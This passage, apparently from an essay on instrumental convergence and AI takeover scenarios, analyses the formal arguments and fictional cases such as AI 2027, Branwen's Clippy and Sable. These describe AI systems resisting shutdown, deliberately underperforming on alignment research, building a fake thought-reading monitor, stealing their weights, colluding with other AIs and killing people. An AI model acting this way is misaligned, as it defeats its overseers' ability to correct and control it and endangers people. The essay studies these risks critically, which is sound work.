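Tarsney and Gallow conflict because they describe outcomes differently. Tarsney assumes, as an idealisation, that the agent is indifferent between being dead and being alive but idle. Gallow lets the agent care about anything, so it may prefer to be dead. Tarsney's assumption fits a paperclip maximiser, which cares only about paperclips, and probably fits most systems built to do a job.

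However, real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others, so neither position includes everything the other offers. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions, by power or anything else, can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. His proof uses a case like the one below, with four possible outcomes. An easy-to-please agent is satisfied with any outcome except one, while a hard-to-please agent is satisfied with only one. Both value satisfactory outcomes at 1 and unsatisfactory ones at 0.

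| What the position allows | Value to the agent that rejects one outcome | Value to the agent that accepts only one |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out any one outcome; the other three are equally likely | 1 | 1/3 |
| Raise any one outcome to 50%; the other three are equally likely | 5/6 | 1/2 |
| Choose any outcome with certainty | 1 | 1 |

The agents disagree about the top two rows, so no ranking of those two positions by power can predict both choices. But neither agent can do better than the bottom row. Tarsney calls this position absolute power, and it is at least as good as any alternative for every agent that maximises expected utility. No real agent could have absolute power, but he shows that nearly absolute power is almost as attractive.

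The prediction is therefore strongest for agents that have a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, but it also depends on how satisfied the agent already is. Suppose both agents are in the top row and can try to gain absolute power, but will end up with an unsatisfactory outcome if they fail. The agent that accepts only one outcome will try if the risk of failure is below two-thirds. The other won't accept any risk, because it already has everything it wants. Tarsney makes the same exception for agents whose prospects are already very good, and another for those that would lose a great deal by seeking power.

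If future AI systems have many rivals, and even the strongest can't get anything close to absolute power, Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be of fairly little use in predicting what they do. Conversely, if a weak agent doesn't try to seize power when it would probably fail, that is little evidence that a strong agent would hold back when it would probably succeed.

An AI that can't judge its odds of success won't be deterred when they are low. Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, warns that training might give models a tendency to seek power whether or not it is useful to them. A model could be excellent at hacking, where success is easy to check, but bad at judging whether a break-in helps a larger plan. It might then carry out dangerous parts of a takeover that had no realistic chance of working. If Taylor is right, this danger could arrive before any system is able to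 take over.

Tarsney also imagines a group of people ordering a pizza who would each accept any toppings another suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza, at nobody's expense. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't defer, so the argument for catastrophe requires both a desire for power and a conflict between what the system wants and what people want.

Some critics complain that showing an agent is "more likely" to seek power is a weak result. Tarsney replies that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. This is clearly true, but his theorems don't establish any such probability for a real system, because they assume random goals.

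### Whether the concept is too vague

Arepo (2026) goes further than the other critics in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, an essay posted on LessWrong in October. Arepo argues that people have used the term "instrumental convergence" so loosely that it may never have made a meaningful prediction about the real world, and that the definition probably can't be fixed. Arepo adds that sweeping predictions made before any evidence existed generally have a poor record, and that forecasts of AI takeover rely far too heavily on this one, given that it is an informal philosophical claim.

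Bostrom's wording invites the complaint that his thesis fits every result and so predicts nothing. He says that "many" agents are "likely" to pursue certain instrumental goals for a "wide range" of final goals and situations, and that they won't if the drawbacks are too great. If an AI system gathers resources, the thesis seems to be confirmed. If it doesn't, a defender can say that the drawbacks must have been too great or that the system wasn't intelligent enough.

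One reply is that instrumental convergence can support inferences even when we don't know the goal. Yudkowsky defines it in a wiki article as the observation that widely different goals can lead to very similar strategies. His example is a huge alien machine strung with superconducting cables. We could tell that somebody had built it for a purpose without knowing the purpose, because many different purposes would call for something like it.

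If 60 out of 100 equally likely goals would lead an agent to build such a machine, and a process without a goal would produce one only once in a million times, then finding the machine favours a goal-directed builder by 600,000 to 1. This inference is substantive because it depends on a list of possible goals and an estimate of how many lead to the same strategy, and either could be wrong.

Turner and colleagues, Gallow and Tarsney all define instrumental convergence clearly enough to prove some versions of the thesis and reject others, so it is also untrue that the term has no precise definition. Arepo's criticism is more convincing as a complaint about how people use the idea. The provable versions concern idealised agents or free resources, and none is nearly as strong as Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Forecasters who cite "instrumental convergence" to support predictions of an AI takeover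 often treat a strong claim as though it were as certain as a much weaker one.

A useful prediction has to specify the system's task, its options, the drawbacks of each option and how likely it is that somebody would stop the system. For example, one might predict that an agent with a long computing job will take idle processors that it has no permission to use if this would double its chance of finishing and the risk of being caught is under 1%. An agent that understood all this but left the processors alone would be evidence against the prediction.

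## The drives of Agent-4 and Agent-5 in AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander published *AI 2027* in April 2025 as their best guess at what the arrival of superhuman AI might look like. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which uses each of its AI systems to help build the next, from Agent-1 in late 2025 to Agent-5 in November 2027. A Chinese rival, DeepCent, stays close behind. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said they wanted to give people something concrete to disagree with and build on.

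Most arguments about instrumental drives concern what a system would do once it has a goal. AI 2027 also explains where the goal comes from. Agent-4 develops a drive for power without anyone at OpenBrain telling it to, because gaining power, in a modest technical sense, kept helping it finish its training tasks.

### From predicting text to pursuing tasks

OpenBrain first trains a network to predict internet text. To do this well, the network learns to imitate whoever might have written a given passage. By the end of this training, it understands human concepts fairly well but has little sense of its own situation, and Kokotajlo and colleagues consider it harmless.

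OpenBrain then successfully trains the model to behave as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. The model now consistently plays one character, an assistant trained by OpenBrain, instead of imitating any author on demand. Since that description is true, the model now also has an accurate representation of itself.

The trouble starts with agency training, in which the model learns by trial and error to carry out long tasks on its own. OpenBrain has a written specification of how its models should behave, the Spec, but the model's score depends mostly on whether it completes its tasks. The helpful character changes in several ways:

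- The meanings of its principles loosen. A false statement no longer counts as dishonest if it is a convenient turn of phrase.
- The balance between its principles shifts. The model comes to think that it may lie if a task requires it, because it has to be helpful as well as honest.
- Useful subgoals, such as gathering information, accumulating resources and flattering people, become goals in their own right.

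Training doesn't correct this drift because, outside a narrow range of checkable claims, it can't distinguish an honest answer from one that only looks honest. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), a companion document, gives another example of how training could distort a principle. Suppose the Spec requires the model to act in humanity's best interests, and the model concludes that humanity would be better off if AI developed more slowly. If it stops work to complain, it completes fewer tasks, and any engineer who notices will probably treat the complaint as a bug. Training therefore favours a model that believes its work is good for humanity.

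Agent-3, the product of this training, is misaligned but not hostile. Apart from its dishonesty, it mostly does what people tell it to and gives little thought to its long-term goals. Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3 and goes through much more training of the same kind, often in huge teams of copies. It comes to understand that its goals differ from OpenBrain's, and it is willing to deceive the company to achieve them.

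### How a means could become an end

The most important of these changes for the theory of drives is that useful subgoals become goals in their own right. At first, the model gathers resources because it reasons that they will help it be a good assistant. Kokotajlo calls this reasoning backchaining, and suggests that training gradually removes it because it uses computing time and sometimes interferes. Eventually the model almost never backchains, but it still gathers resources, now as an end in itself.

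Suppose that each training task is worth 100 points, and that checking whether more compute would help takes time that lowers the model's score by 1 point. In one task in 100, more compute wouldn't help, and taking it anyway would lose the model 50 points. Checking then saves half a point per task on average but loses a full point, so training favours a model that doesn't check. If more compute wouldn't help in one task in ten, checking would save 5 points per task on average, and training would favour a model that kept checking.

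If the mechanism works this way, it should produce intrinsic drives only towards things that were useful in nearly all the training tasks. Developers could then weaken the drive to acquire resources by adding many tasks in which extra resources are useless or harmful, though the model might learn to hold back only in tasks of that kind.

The saving in computing time seems to be the less convincing part of the explanation, because a system that reasons about a task for hours gains almost nothing by leaving out one sentence about why it wants more processors. It is more plausible that this reasoning interferes with the task. A model that remembers it is gathering information to be helpful and harmless will sometimes conclude that it should stop, which may lower its score.

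In the classical argument, an AI seeks power only as a means to its final goal. Omohundro's chess robot would stop acquiring computers if it learned that they wouldn't improve its chess, whereas a system with an intrinsic drive for power would keep acquiring them. The newer argument requires that training tasks often reward gaining power. It doesn't require a misaligned final goal at the outset, or any assumption about which goals are most common.

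AI 2027 refers readers to Alex Turner, who had by then become a critic of how people used his power-seeking theorems. In an essay on his website, Turner argues that people will train AI systems to complete tasks reliably and that many of those tasks involve gaining power, so training will keep reinforcing whatever in the network led it to gain power. He thinks this will probably include a tendency to gain power for the system itself, not only for its user. In his summary on the Alignment Forum, he claims only that there is a "decent chance" of this.

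A weak form of the drive would be wasteful but not dangerous. Turner imagines a system that tends to reserve a little more compute than it needs, or moves some of the money it earns for a user into its own Bitcoin wallet. A system with a strong form might copy itself to another cluster "just in case" and explain that this would help it serve the user. It could do this without any long-term plan, and even while caring about people and believing itself to be aligned.

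Turner compares this to sycophancy in chatbots. Developers reward answers that people approve of, and people tend to approve of flattery, so the chatbot learns to flatter. The comparison makes his argument more plausible, because training may well have produced sycophancy even though developers didn't want it. But a chatbot can flatter people in almost any conversation, while relatively few tasks reward an agent for gaining power that it keeps after the task ends.

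In the discussion of *Intrinsic Power-Seeking* on LessWrong, the writer Gwern objected that Turner's intrinsic drives are just the familiar instrumental ones. Gwern argued that a good agent keeps spare compute for the same reason that people buy insurance, even if it can't say what the compute will be used for, and that every agent has to stop deliberating at some point and act. Another commenter paraphrased Turner as replying that the system as a whole would want power, but not because a larger plan required it.

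Gwern is right that instrumental and intrinsic drives for power would usually look the same, since keeping something in reserve is usually sensible. They would differ when power had no further use. An agent that had finished its last task and expected no others would have no instrumental reason to keep buying compute, but one with an intrinsic drive might keep buying it anyway. Another participant in the discussion suggested an intermediate case, in which an agent is biased towards gathering too much power because doing so had so often worked before.

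The similarity is a problem for developers even if the distinction is sound. A system that gains power temporarily to finish a job and one whose goal is to keep it may take the same actions in training. If so, they earn the same reward, whether developers judge the result or the steps taken to reach it. Turner therefore favours training signals that depend on what happens inside the network.

### What Agent-4 wants

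Agent-4 has no single goal. Its central drives, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues, are mundane ones such as writing code that works, finding problems quickly and budgeting compute well. Training also reinforces broader drives towards knowledge, curiosity and power. Agent-4 wants to keep doing AI research and growing in understanding and influence, and to avoid losing power or being shut down. It treats the Spec as a constraint, much as a profit-minded chief executive treats regulations.

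Kokotajlo and colleagues use "power" in much the same sense as Turner's theorems, so in Agent-4's training, gaining power might mean reserving more processors. They suggest that the drive for power may generalise to settings where gaining it would look more like politics. This is a big inference, because a system rewarded in training for reserving processors may have learned only to do that.

AI 2027 also assumes that Agent-4 hardly cares about human preferences, about as much as most people care about the preferences of insects. It calls this assumption uncertain and says it is quite plausible that Agent-4 would care about people to some extent. The assumption matters a good deal because even slight concern might be enough to save people.

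### Why the collective resists shutdown when its copies don't

By September 2027 OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a human. Individual copies don't mind being shut down, because shutdowns are routine in research and a copy that resisted would hold up the work. But the collective and medium-sized groups within it do try to preserve themselves and gain resources. Kokotajlo and colleagues give two reasons, which also apply to human organisations. Survival and resources help a group get everything else it wants, and groups that don't pursue them tend to lose out to groups that do.

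A single copy of Agent-4 is like the coffee robot whose owner would send a replacement, because research continues when one copy stops. But if OpenBrain shut down every copy, the research would stop or pass to a system with different aims. The point about competition is harder to apply because OpenBrain has only one Agent-4 collective, though groups within it might compete for compute.

All the copies have the same weights, so the collective's aims must come from each copy's dispositions. Each copy would have to care about the success of the whole rather than its own survival. This seems plausible for a system whose training rewarded large teams, so testing whether one copy accepts shutdown would reveal little. OpenBrain would need to know whether copies would help retire the entire model.

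Agent-4 doesn't try to escape from its data centre, because it has more to gain by staying. As long as it seems aligned, OpenBrain will keep giving it more responsibility, including the design of Agent-5, whereas somebody would eventually notice an escape. AI 2027 also gives reasons why a system like Agent-4 might try to escape. It might doubt that it could align its successor to itself, and copies outside the data centre could act without human approval. Getting caught might also do it little harm if OpenBrain was in too much of a hurry to respond properly.

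Agent-4 therefore resists quietly. It does most of its work well, partly because training has given it an impulse to solve problems and partly because OpenBrain would notice and retrain it if it stopped being useful. But it deliberately underperforms on the small part of alignment research that might expose it, and on research that would lead OpenBrain to replace it with a system it hadn't shaped.

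OpenBrain discovers some of this by adding random noise to copies of Agent-4. Noise should make a system perform worse, but these copies do better on some alignment tasks, as if the noise had disrupted deliberate underperformance. Probes of the network's internal activity also suggest that Agent-4 often thinks about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated work. The evidence is circumstantial, since the probes sometimes give false alarms. Kokotajlo and colleagues think it very plausible that a real company would miss such scheming altogether.

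### Agent-5 and the race ending

In October 2027, a committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4. In the ending that Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote first and considered more plausible, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 then faces the successor problem as it designs Agent-5. It has 300,000 copies to work on this, while OpenBrain has about ten human alignment researchers. Agent-4 can do most of the work openly, because aligning Agent-5 to Agent-4 requires much the same research as aligning it to the Spec.

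Agent-4 can't give Agent-5 its own goals because it hasn't worked out what they are. It has many conflicting drives and doesn't know which are its real goals and which are only urges or strategies. It puts off the question and gives Agent-5 one goal, to "make the world safe for Agent-4". Agent-5 is to gather power and resources and eliminate threats, so that Agent-4 can later grow in whatever way it decides it wants to.

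Agent-4's decision to design Agent-5 to gain power, before settling its own goals, fits the classical argument for instrumental drives. An agent that hasn't settled what it wants has good reason to seek power, because power will help with most of the goals it might choose. Agent-4 wants power for its own sake, along with many other things, while gaining power is close to being Agent-5's whole purpose.

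Agent-5 is also more like the agents in Omohundro's and Bostrom's theories than Agent-4 is. Agent-4 untangles its own network and rewrites much of it as readable code, and the resulting system, Agent-5, pursues its goal with ruthless efficiency. Critics who think trained systems are too messy for the theory therefore have to consider that a messy system might build a tidy one. But in the story Agent-4 does this within about two months, although its own developers had failed at it. The goal Agent-4 chooses for Agent-5 is also vague. For example, Agent-5 might decide that Agent-4 would be safest if it never changed.

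Agent-5 gains power mainly by being useful and by controlling what its overseers see. It builds a tool that supposedly reads an AI system's thoughts. The tool is accurate in every test but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. By the end of 2027, Agent-5 is advising senior officials and quietly trading favours. Kokotajlo and colleagues stress that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist.

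At that point Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup, but people could probably still shut it down, so it waits. It cares much more about reliability than speed, because starting to colonise space a few years late would reduce the resources it could eventually reach by only a tiny fraction. If that fraction were a millionth, waiting would be worthwhile as long as it lowered the risk of failure by more than about one in a million.

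In 2028 the United States and China set up special economic zones where AI systems direct the building of factories, weapons and robots. Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart secretly agree to support each other against humans. In 2029 the two countries sign a peace deal and replace both systems with Consensus-1. It serves a compromise between the goals of the two misaligned systems, though the two countries believe it will serve both nations.

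In AI 2027, the robot economy has run out of room by 2030. Consensus-1 builds around people for about three months, then finds them too much of an obstacle and kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Like the indifferent agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, it has another use for the space people occupy, and it doesn't act out of hatred.

The story ends with laboratories and data centres covering the Earth. Bioengineered, humanlike creatures sit in office-like rooms, looking at research results and excitedly approving of everything, because this satisfies some of Agent-4's drives. The classical argument gives no reason to expect this. Human approval was once useful to Agent-4, but a system that sought approval only as a means would stop seeking it once no one's approval could help.

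### The slowdown ending

In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain locks the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to communicate, so they have to write to each other in English. Researchers then question isolated copies from earlier weeks about their work. Unable to coordinate, the copies tell contradictory lies, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down.

The company goes back to an earlier pretrained model and builds Safer-1, which reasons in English that people can read. Its training tasks are largely the same, so it still develops misaligned goals and a tendency to seek power, but it can't plot much without somebody noticing. It is also less capable than Agent-4. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that Safer-1 speeds up AI research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4.

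Researchers use Safer-1 to try out many training methods, comparing each resulting model's thoughts with the Spec, until they find a method that produces an aligned model, Safer-2. This is the weakest step in the slowdown ending, because researchers who keep changing the training until a model's thoughts look right may end up with a misaligned model whose thoughts hide the problem. OpenBrain tries to avoid this by not training the thoughts to look good, but choosing between training methods based on those thoughts creates some of the same pressure.

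DeepCent tries a quick fix instead, and its model develops much the same drives as Agent-4, for power, compute and the kinds of information that helped it solve its training tasks. Safer-4, OpenBrain's aligned superintelligence, gets the model to cooperate in exchange for a share of the resources in space. Humans stay in control, though only a small group of them controls the AI systems. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote this path as the most likely way for humans to keep control from that point in the story, but they say they don't recommend it.

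### How likely they thought such goals were

The drives in AI 2027 are one of several possibilities. Kokotajlo sorts the goals that a system like Agent-3 might have into six hypotheses. He, Larsen and Lifland each estimated how likely each kind of goal was to feature prominently in an accurate account of the system's behaviour. Each person's estimates add up to more than 100% because more than one kind of goal can feature prominently.

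| What the system would pursue | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goals in the Spec | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers intended, even where the Spec differs | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| An unintended version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward, or whatever training would reward | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies or convergent goals | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else, such as ideas from science fiction or its own moral reasoning | 50% | 90% | 50% |

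A proxy is something that coincided with reward in training but may not do so elsewhere. Kokotajlo's main example is an experiment in which a small neural network learned to find cheese in virtual mazes. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right area. When researchers put it elsewhere, the network moved past the cheese and headed for the top-right corner. Both "get the cheese" and "go to the top-right corner, then get any cheese there" would have earned full reward in training, and the network learned the second.

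Convergent goals, such as knowledge and resources, would be a special kind of proxy. Kokotajlo suggests that a system might develop something like curiosity because learning is often useful, or something like boredom because repetitive situations are often traps. He sees a partial parallel in humans, who mostly don't care directly about spreading their genes but do care about things like reputation.

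The 50%, 80% and 50% in the table also cover harmless proxies, so they are not estimates of how likely the system is to want power. Kokotajlo imagines a system that has played thousands of video games in training and gets distracted at work by any visible score counter. He acknowledges that convergent goals are quite specific compared with all the other proxies a system might learn. Varied training might still favour convergent goals, since resources are useful in many kinds of task while a corner is a good proxy only in certain mazes, but the maze experiment doesn't test this.

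Kokotajlo raises another objection to the whole category: the intended goals would also earn high reward in training. If a model understands the Spec and can do well by following it, it's unclear why training should lead to other goals. He answers that training may sometimes reward breaking the Spec, for example when a model appears honest but isn't. How often this happens would then matter a great deal.

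All three also thought it likely (80%, 90% and 80%) that the system would pursue different goals in different circumstances. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, a system usually does whatever training rewards but obeys the Spec whenever the Spec clearly forbids something. Such a system might take too much compute and misrepresent its results, but it would presumably refuse to kill everyone. The race ending therefore requires the stronger assumption that Agent-4 values the Spec only as a means to an end.

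The story also depends on Agent-4 reasoning in a form that people can't read. Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that if the first systems to automate AI research still think mostly in honest English, misalignment will be much easier to notice, and their story would have to be considerably more optimistic.

In July 2025 they pushed their median forecast for a superhuman coder 1.5 years later, though they still considered 2027 a serious possibility. A superhuman coder is an AI system that can do all the coding work of an AI company's best engineer, faster and more cheaply. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that when they published, 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, and their medians had been somewhat later. Another note, from December, gives Lifland's original median for the superhuman coder as 2030.

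AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes the scenario by giving OpenBrain two strong American rivals. The proposed origin of Agent-4's drives doesn't depend on when systems like it arrive, but if they arrive later than 2027, researchers will have more time to find out whether training turns useful subgoals into goals in their own right.

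## Other takeover scenarios and their critics

In AI 2027, training turns useful subgoals into goals, and Agent-5 gains power by waiting until people trust it. Other writers give their systems different reasons to seek power. The model in Gwern Branwen's short story *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) cares only about reward. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares spend three chapters of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) on Sable, a superhuman system with aims that nobody chose. The AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario gives Agent-4 rivals that might stop it. Taylor's "misguided power-seeking" concerns systems that try to gain power with no real chance of success.

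| Scenario | Final goal | First drive to appear | How the system meets oversight | What the plot must assume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branwen's story | Its own reward | Control of its surroundings | Escapes, then hurries to grow before anyone reacts | A lucky leap in ability that nobody notices |
| Sable | Strange aims that training produced by accident | Freedom from monitoring | Secretly runs a copy of itself elsewhere | Almost no testing, regulation or suspicion |
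| Several competing AIs | Agent-4's own long-term goals | Goal preservation | Looks for allies, then bargains | Deals between AI systems that hold |
| Misguided power-seeking | Any, with a separate tendency to seek power | Power for its own sake | Acts without judging its chances properly | Dangerous skills that arrive before good judgement |

### A model that wants only reward

In Branwen's story, a researcher at the fictional company MoogleBook goes out to a bar after starting an experiment that breeds neural networks, keeping those that earn the most reward on a huge range of tasks. One of them, HQU, learns that it can usually solve a problem by taking control of the environment. After some lucky improvements, it develops a concept of itself as an agent in a world and infers that its reward comes from software running on computers much like its own.

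HQU understands that people would call it cheating to change the reward directly, but it doesn't care. Raising a number in a computer's memory requires almost no resources, but making sure that nobody ever lowers it or switches off the computer is much harder. HQU concludes that it would have to take over the world to ensure this.

Role-play also pushes HQU towards this plan. It reads an old web page about Clippy, an AI that turns on its makers to manufacture paperclips, and notices that Clippy's situation resembles its own. HQU assigns a 0.001% probability to being Clippy, and begins to favour actions that Clippy would take. It then treats those actions as evidence that it is Clippy. The probability reaches 0.1% and rises by one unit of log odds an hour, which (using natural logarithms) would take it past 50% in about seven hours.

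This is an odd argument about a rational agent, because what HQU could gain from a takeover depends on whether the takeover would succeed, not on which character HQU is. It makes more sense as an account of a text predictor taking on a role, with fiction about AI as one cause of the disaster.

After escaping, the system, now calling itself Clippy, has to decide how fast to grow. Growing quietly for years would be safer if nobody has noticed, but if somebody has, its only copy may not last long. Suppose the slow plan works 90% of the time if nobody has noticed and never if somebody has, while the fast plan works 75% of the time either way. The fast plan is then better once the chance that somebody has noticed exceeds about 17%. Clippy chooses to grow fast. Agent-5 is also trying to maximise its chance of success, but it can wait because its overseers trust it.

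Clippy steals money to buy compute because earning it honestly would take longer and give people more time to destroy it. Branwen suggests that a tenfold increase in computing power for search might add 200 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, which would raise an even chance of winning to about 76%. A hundredfold increase would raise it to 91% and a ten-thousandfold increase to 99%. The gains shrink, but Clippy keeps adding compute because the reward at stake is so large. Even after it has eliminated humanity, it turns to the stars, since it can't be completely certain that there are no aliens to threaten its computers.

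The drives follow quite naturally from the goal, so the doubtful assumption is that the system would have that goal. Turner objects that reward shapes a system in training but doesn't necessarily become its goal. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland disagreed widely about whether a system like Agent-3 would pursue reward.

The plot also depends on a great deal of luck. HQU's training run is perhaps a hundredth the size of the largest one, yet HQU overtakes every other system within days. If an overnight search can find a network this powerful, other researchers should already have found some that were nearly as good, and people should have had some practice dealing with them.

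### Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training a mind to succeed also trains it to want things, as Jakub Kraus explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), a review of their book for the legal and security site Lawfare. Their argument doesn't rely on reward as the final goal. They use "want" in the mundane sense that a chess engine behaves as if it wants to win. Engines that protect their queens win more often, so training produces engines that do this. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same process to give a superintelligence "strange alien purposes" that have little to do with what its developers intended.

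Sable gets around its safeguards, steals its own weights and runs a copy that nobody monitors. It gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. It improves itself into a true superintelligence only after this, then covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels and sends probes into space. Waiting to improve itself is consistent with the successor problem, since a system that isn't sure it can preserve its goals has a reason to secure its position before rewriting itself. The solar panels follow from the classical argument about resources.

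Kraus finds the setting less believable than the motive. At the start of the story, Sable can already solve the Riemann hypothesis, yet its developers do no real safety testing and hundreds of companies adopt it just as uncritically. There are no meaningful AI regulations. Intelligence agencies that detect Sable's cyberattacks blame human hackers, and nobody suspects an AI during a plague that lasts for years. Kraus considers these assumptions unrealistic for 2025 and even less so for a world with systems as capable as Sable.

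Kraus was right that the world would not stay as inattentive as the one in the Sable story. By late 2026, outside evaluators such as METR were testing leading models, and Europe had its AI Act. But these tests and laws might not stop a system that was trying to hide its aims, so Kraus's point weakens the story's details more than its conclusion.

### Several AIs competing for control

In the later scenario from the AI Futures Project, OpenBrain's American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, begin 2027 only a month behind it. Agent-4's first concern is to preserve its goals by designing successors that share them. It expects that OpenBrain may discover this and shut down or retrain it, so it prepares to leave.

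Escaping on its own would give Agent-4 little compute and no powerful allies, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. The copy reaches DeepCent, whose own model, Deep-1, is also misaligned. The two systems agree to cooperate. Each would betray the other if it could seize power alone, but neither can, so the alliance lasts.

In this scenario, Agent-4 gets much of its power from people who want power for themselves. After the American government orders OpenBrain to shut it down, Agent-4 offers its services to governments that fear American dominance, and more than a dozen accept. It also encourages the crime and international tension that make governments more willing to depend on it.

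By December, Agent-4 and Deep-2, the improved version of Deep-1, estimate that they have a 10% chance of taking over the world. Waiting would lower that chance, because the United States has more compute and is rapidly improving Elara-3, an aligned model from Elaris. They offer to leave the Earth alone in return for most of space. Deep-2 would get 50%, Agent-4 25%, and Elara-3 25% on behalf of the United States and its allies.

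This is an excellent deal for the misaligned systems. If they value space in proportion to how much of it they control, a certain 75% is far better than a 10% chance of everything. The American side has more reason to hesitate. If it would win everything in the other 90% of cases without losses, it should accept a quarter only if a quarter is worth more than 90% as much to it as the whole. That could well be true of people who mainly want to survive and flourish; in Tarsney's terms, they are easier to please than Agent-4. The death and destruction of a war would make the deal look better still.

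Agent-4 and Deep-2 exploit this difference by asking for more than their strength would justify, because they know that Elara-3 wants to avoid both bloodshed and the risk of losing everything. Sharing human concerns can therefore weaken an aligned system's bargaining position.

All three systems also need a way to enforce the deal, since any of them might later become strong enough to break it. They design a new system, Consensus-1, to run on most of the world's AI chips. Making enough suitable chips takes nearly a year, during which governments shut down about 90% of the compute used for AI and watch for hidden data centres. At the end, the systems still aren't certain that they have given Consensus-1 the right goals, so even superhuman designers face the successor problem.

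The scenario's main author is unsure whether having more companies at the frontier makes a good outcome more likely. If each of four companies independently has a 30% chance of producing an aligned system, there is a 76% chance that at least one succeeds but less than a 1% chance that all do. More companies therefore help if one aligned system can protect everyone from the rest, and hurt if one misaligned system can do irreparable damage. An aligned system has human support and does not have to maintain a false story, while a misaligned one can break laws and cause harm without anyone's permission, which helps it most where attack is easier than defence.

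### Power-seeking that cannot succeed

Branwen's Clippy, Sable and Agent-4 all judge their chances of success accurately. Carlsmith requires this in his definition of an attempted takeover in *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*. The system must choose its plan partly because it predicts that the plan will help it take over, the choice must be rational from its own point of view, and its estimate of its chances must be reasonably accurate. Carlsmith allows that these assumptions could be relaxed, and Taylor relaxes them.

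Taylor thinks that a model could acquire a tendency to seek power from reinforcement learning, as Agent-4 does, or from the character it adopts, as HQU does. Neither source guarantees that the model can judge whether a plan is likely to work.

Suppose a system values a successful takeover at 100, a failed attempt at −1 and doing nothing at 0. It should try only if its chance of success is above about 1%. If the real chance is 0.1%, a well-calibrated system will not try. A system that overestimates the chance at 5% will try, and one that seeks power for its own sake may never do the calculation. Making a takeover harder would deter the first system but not the other two.

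Taylor therefore recommends more emphasis on option control, which means limiting what a system can do instead of relying on its motives or judgement. This might also help against rational attempts, which he expects to come later.

His scenario requires fewer assumptions than the others because it doesn't depend on anyone losing a war. But it needs a system that is competent enough to carry out dangerous steps yet unable to recognize that they will achieve nothing. Such a system might cause damage in scattered incidents that people would see as accidents rather than a bid for power.

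### AI 2040 as a recommendation

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) describes what its writers think would keep such systems in check. In this scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The two governments also deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", an AI version of nuclear deterrence that puts computing hardware at risk instead of cities.

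Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) stressed when announcing *AI 2040* that the scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction. They consider it plausible enough to aim for, but its events are not evidence of what they expect to happen.

Most of these measures would remove conditions that a system needs for a takeover, whatever its goals. Sable's takeover depends on developers not looking closely, and Agent-4's depends on a race that leaves OpenBrain little time to investigate. Public research would let more people look for problems, and a slower pace would give them time to act on what they found. The plan seems less suited to preventing misguided power-seeking, which needs neither a lead nor much secrecy, and having dozens of companies at the frontier would give it more places to occur.

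### Whether the stories can be wrong

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, the sharpest attack on this kind of writing, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Yudkowsky and Soares support their conclusion with parables and the story of Sable instead of evidence. The three founded Mechanize, which builds simulated work environments for training AI agents and aims to automate human labour. The company has a commercial interest in this dispute, but the argument still deserves an answer.

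Barnett and his co-founders want a theory of how training produces motives that also makes predictions about weaker systems. They don't demand proof from an existing hostile superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares treat a chatbot's friendliness as poor evidence of its motives, since developers trained it to act friendly. Barnett and his colleagues reply that one could dismiss any good behaviour this way. A co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, they argue, but we rightly ignore that possibility without specific evidence.

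The cookie comparison is less persuasive than it looks. We trust the colleague because countless people have shared food at work and hardly any have poisoned it. We have no comparable record for AI systems that could take over the world if they chose to.

Barnett and colleagues have a stronger objection to how Yudkowsky and Soares use bad behaviour as evidence. The book's online supplement lists misconduct by current models to support the view that training produces alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that the misconduct is rare and looks human. It supports Yudkowsky and Soares's theory only if it is more likely under that theory than under rival theories. If the theory fits friendly and unfriendly models equally well, neither kind of model is evidence for it.

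A dated scenario is less vulnerable to this criticism than a general theory because readers can check its parts against events. Kokotajlo and colleagues aimed for predictive accuracy in *AI 2027* and accepted that being concrete meant describing one of many possible futures. They also offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios. Even if an early section proves accurate, it is hard to decide what that implies about the ending.

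In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026), Jake Steckler, a former US Army company commander, grants that some writers foresaw what early losses of control would look like, but warns against assuming that the rest of their story will follow. Suppose you give a takeover theory a 5% chance of being true, and AI agents then escape from a test environment. If the escape was 80% likely under the theory and 40% likely under its rivals, your confidence in the theory should rise to about 10%. If it was also 80% likely under the rivals, your confidence should stay at 5%. Many people who think a takeover unlikely also expect agents to misbehave, so a correct prediction of misbehaviour is fairly weak evidence for a takeover.

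### Many steps, many routes

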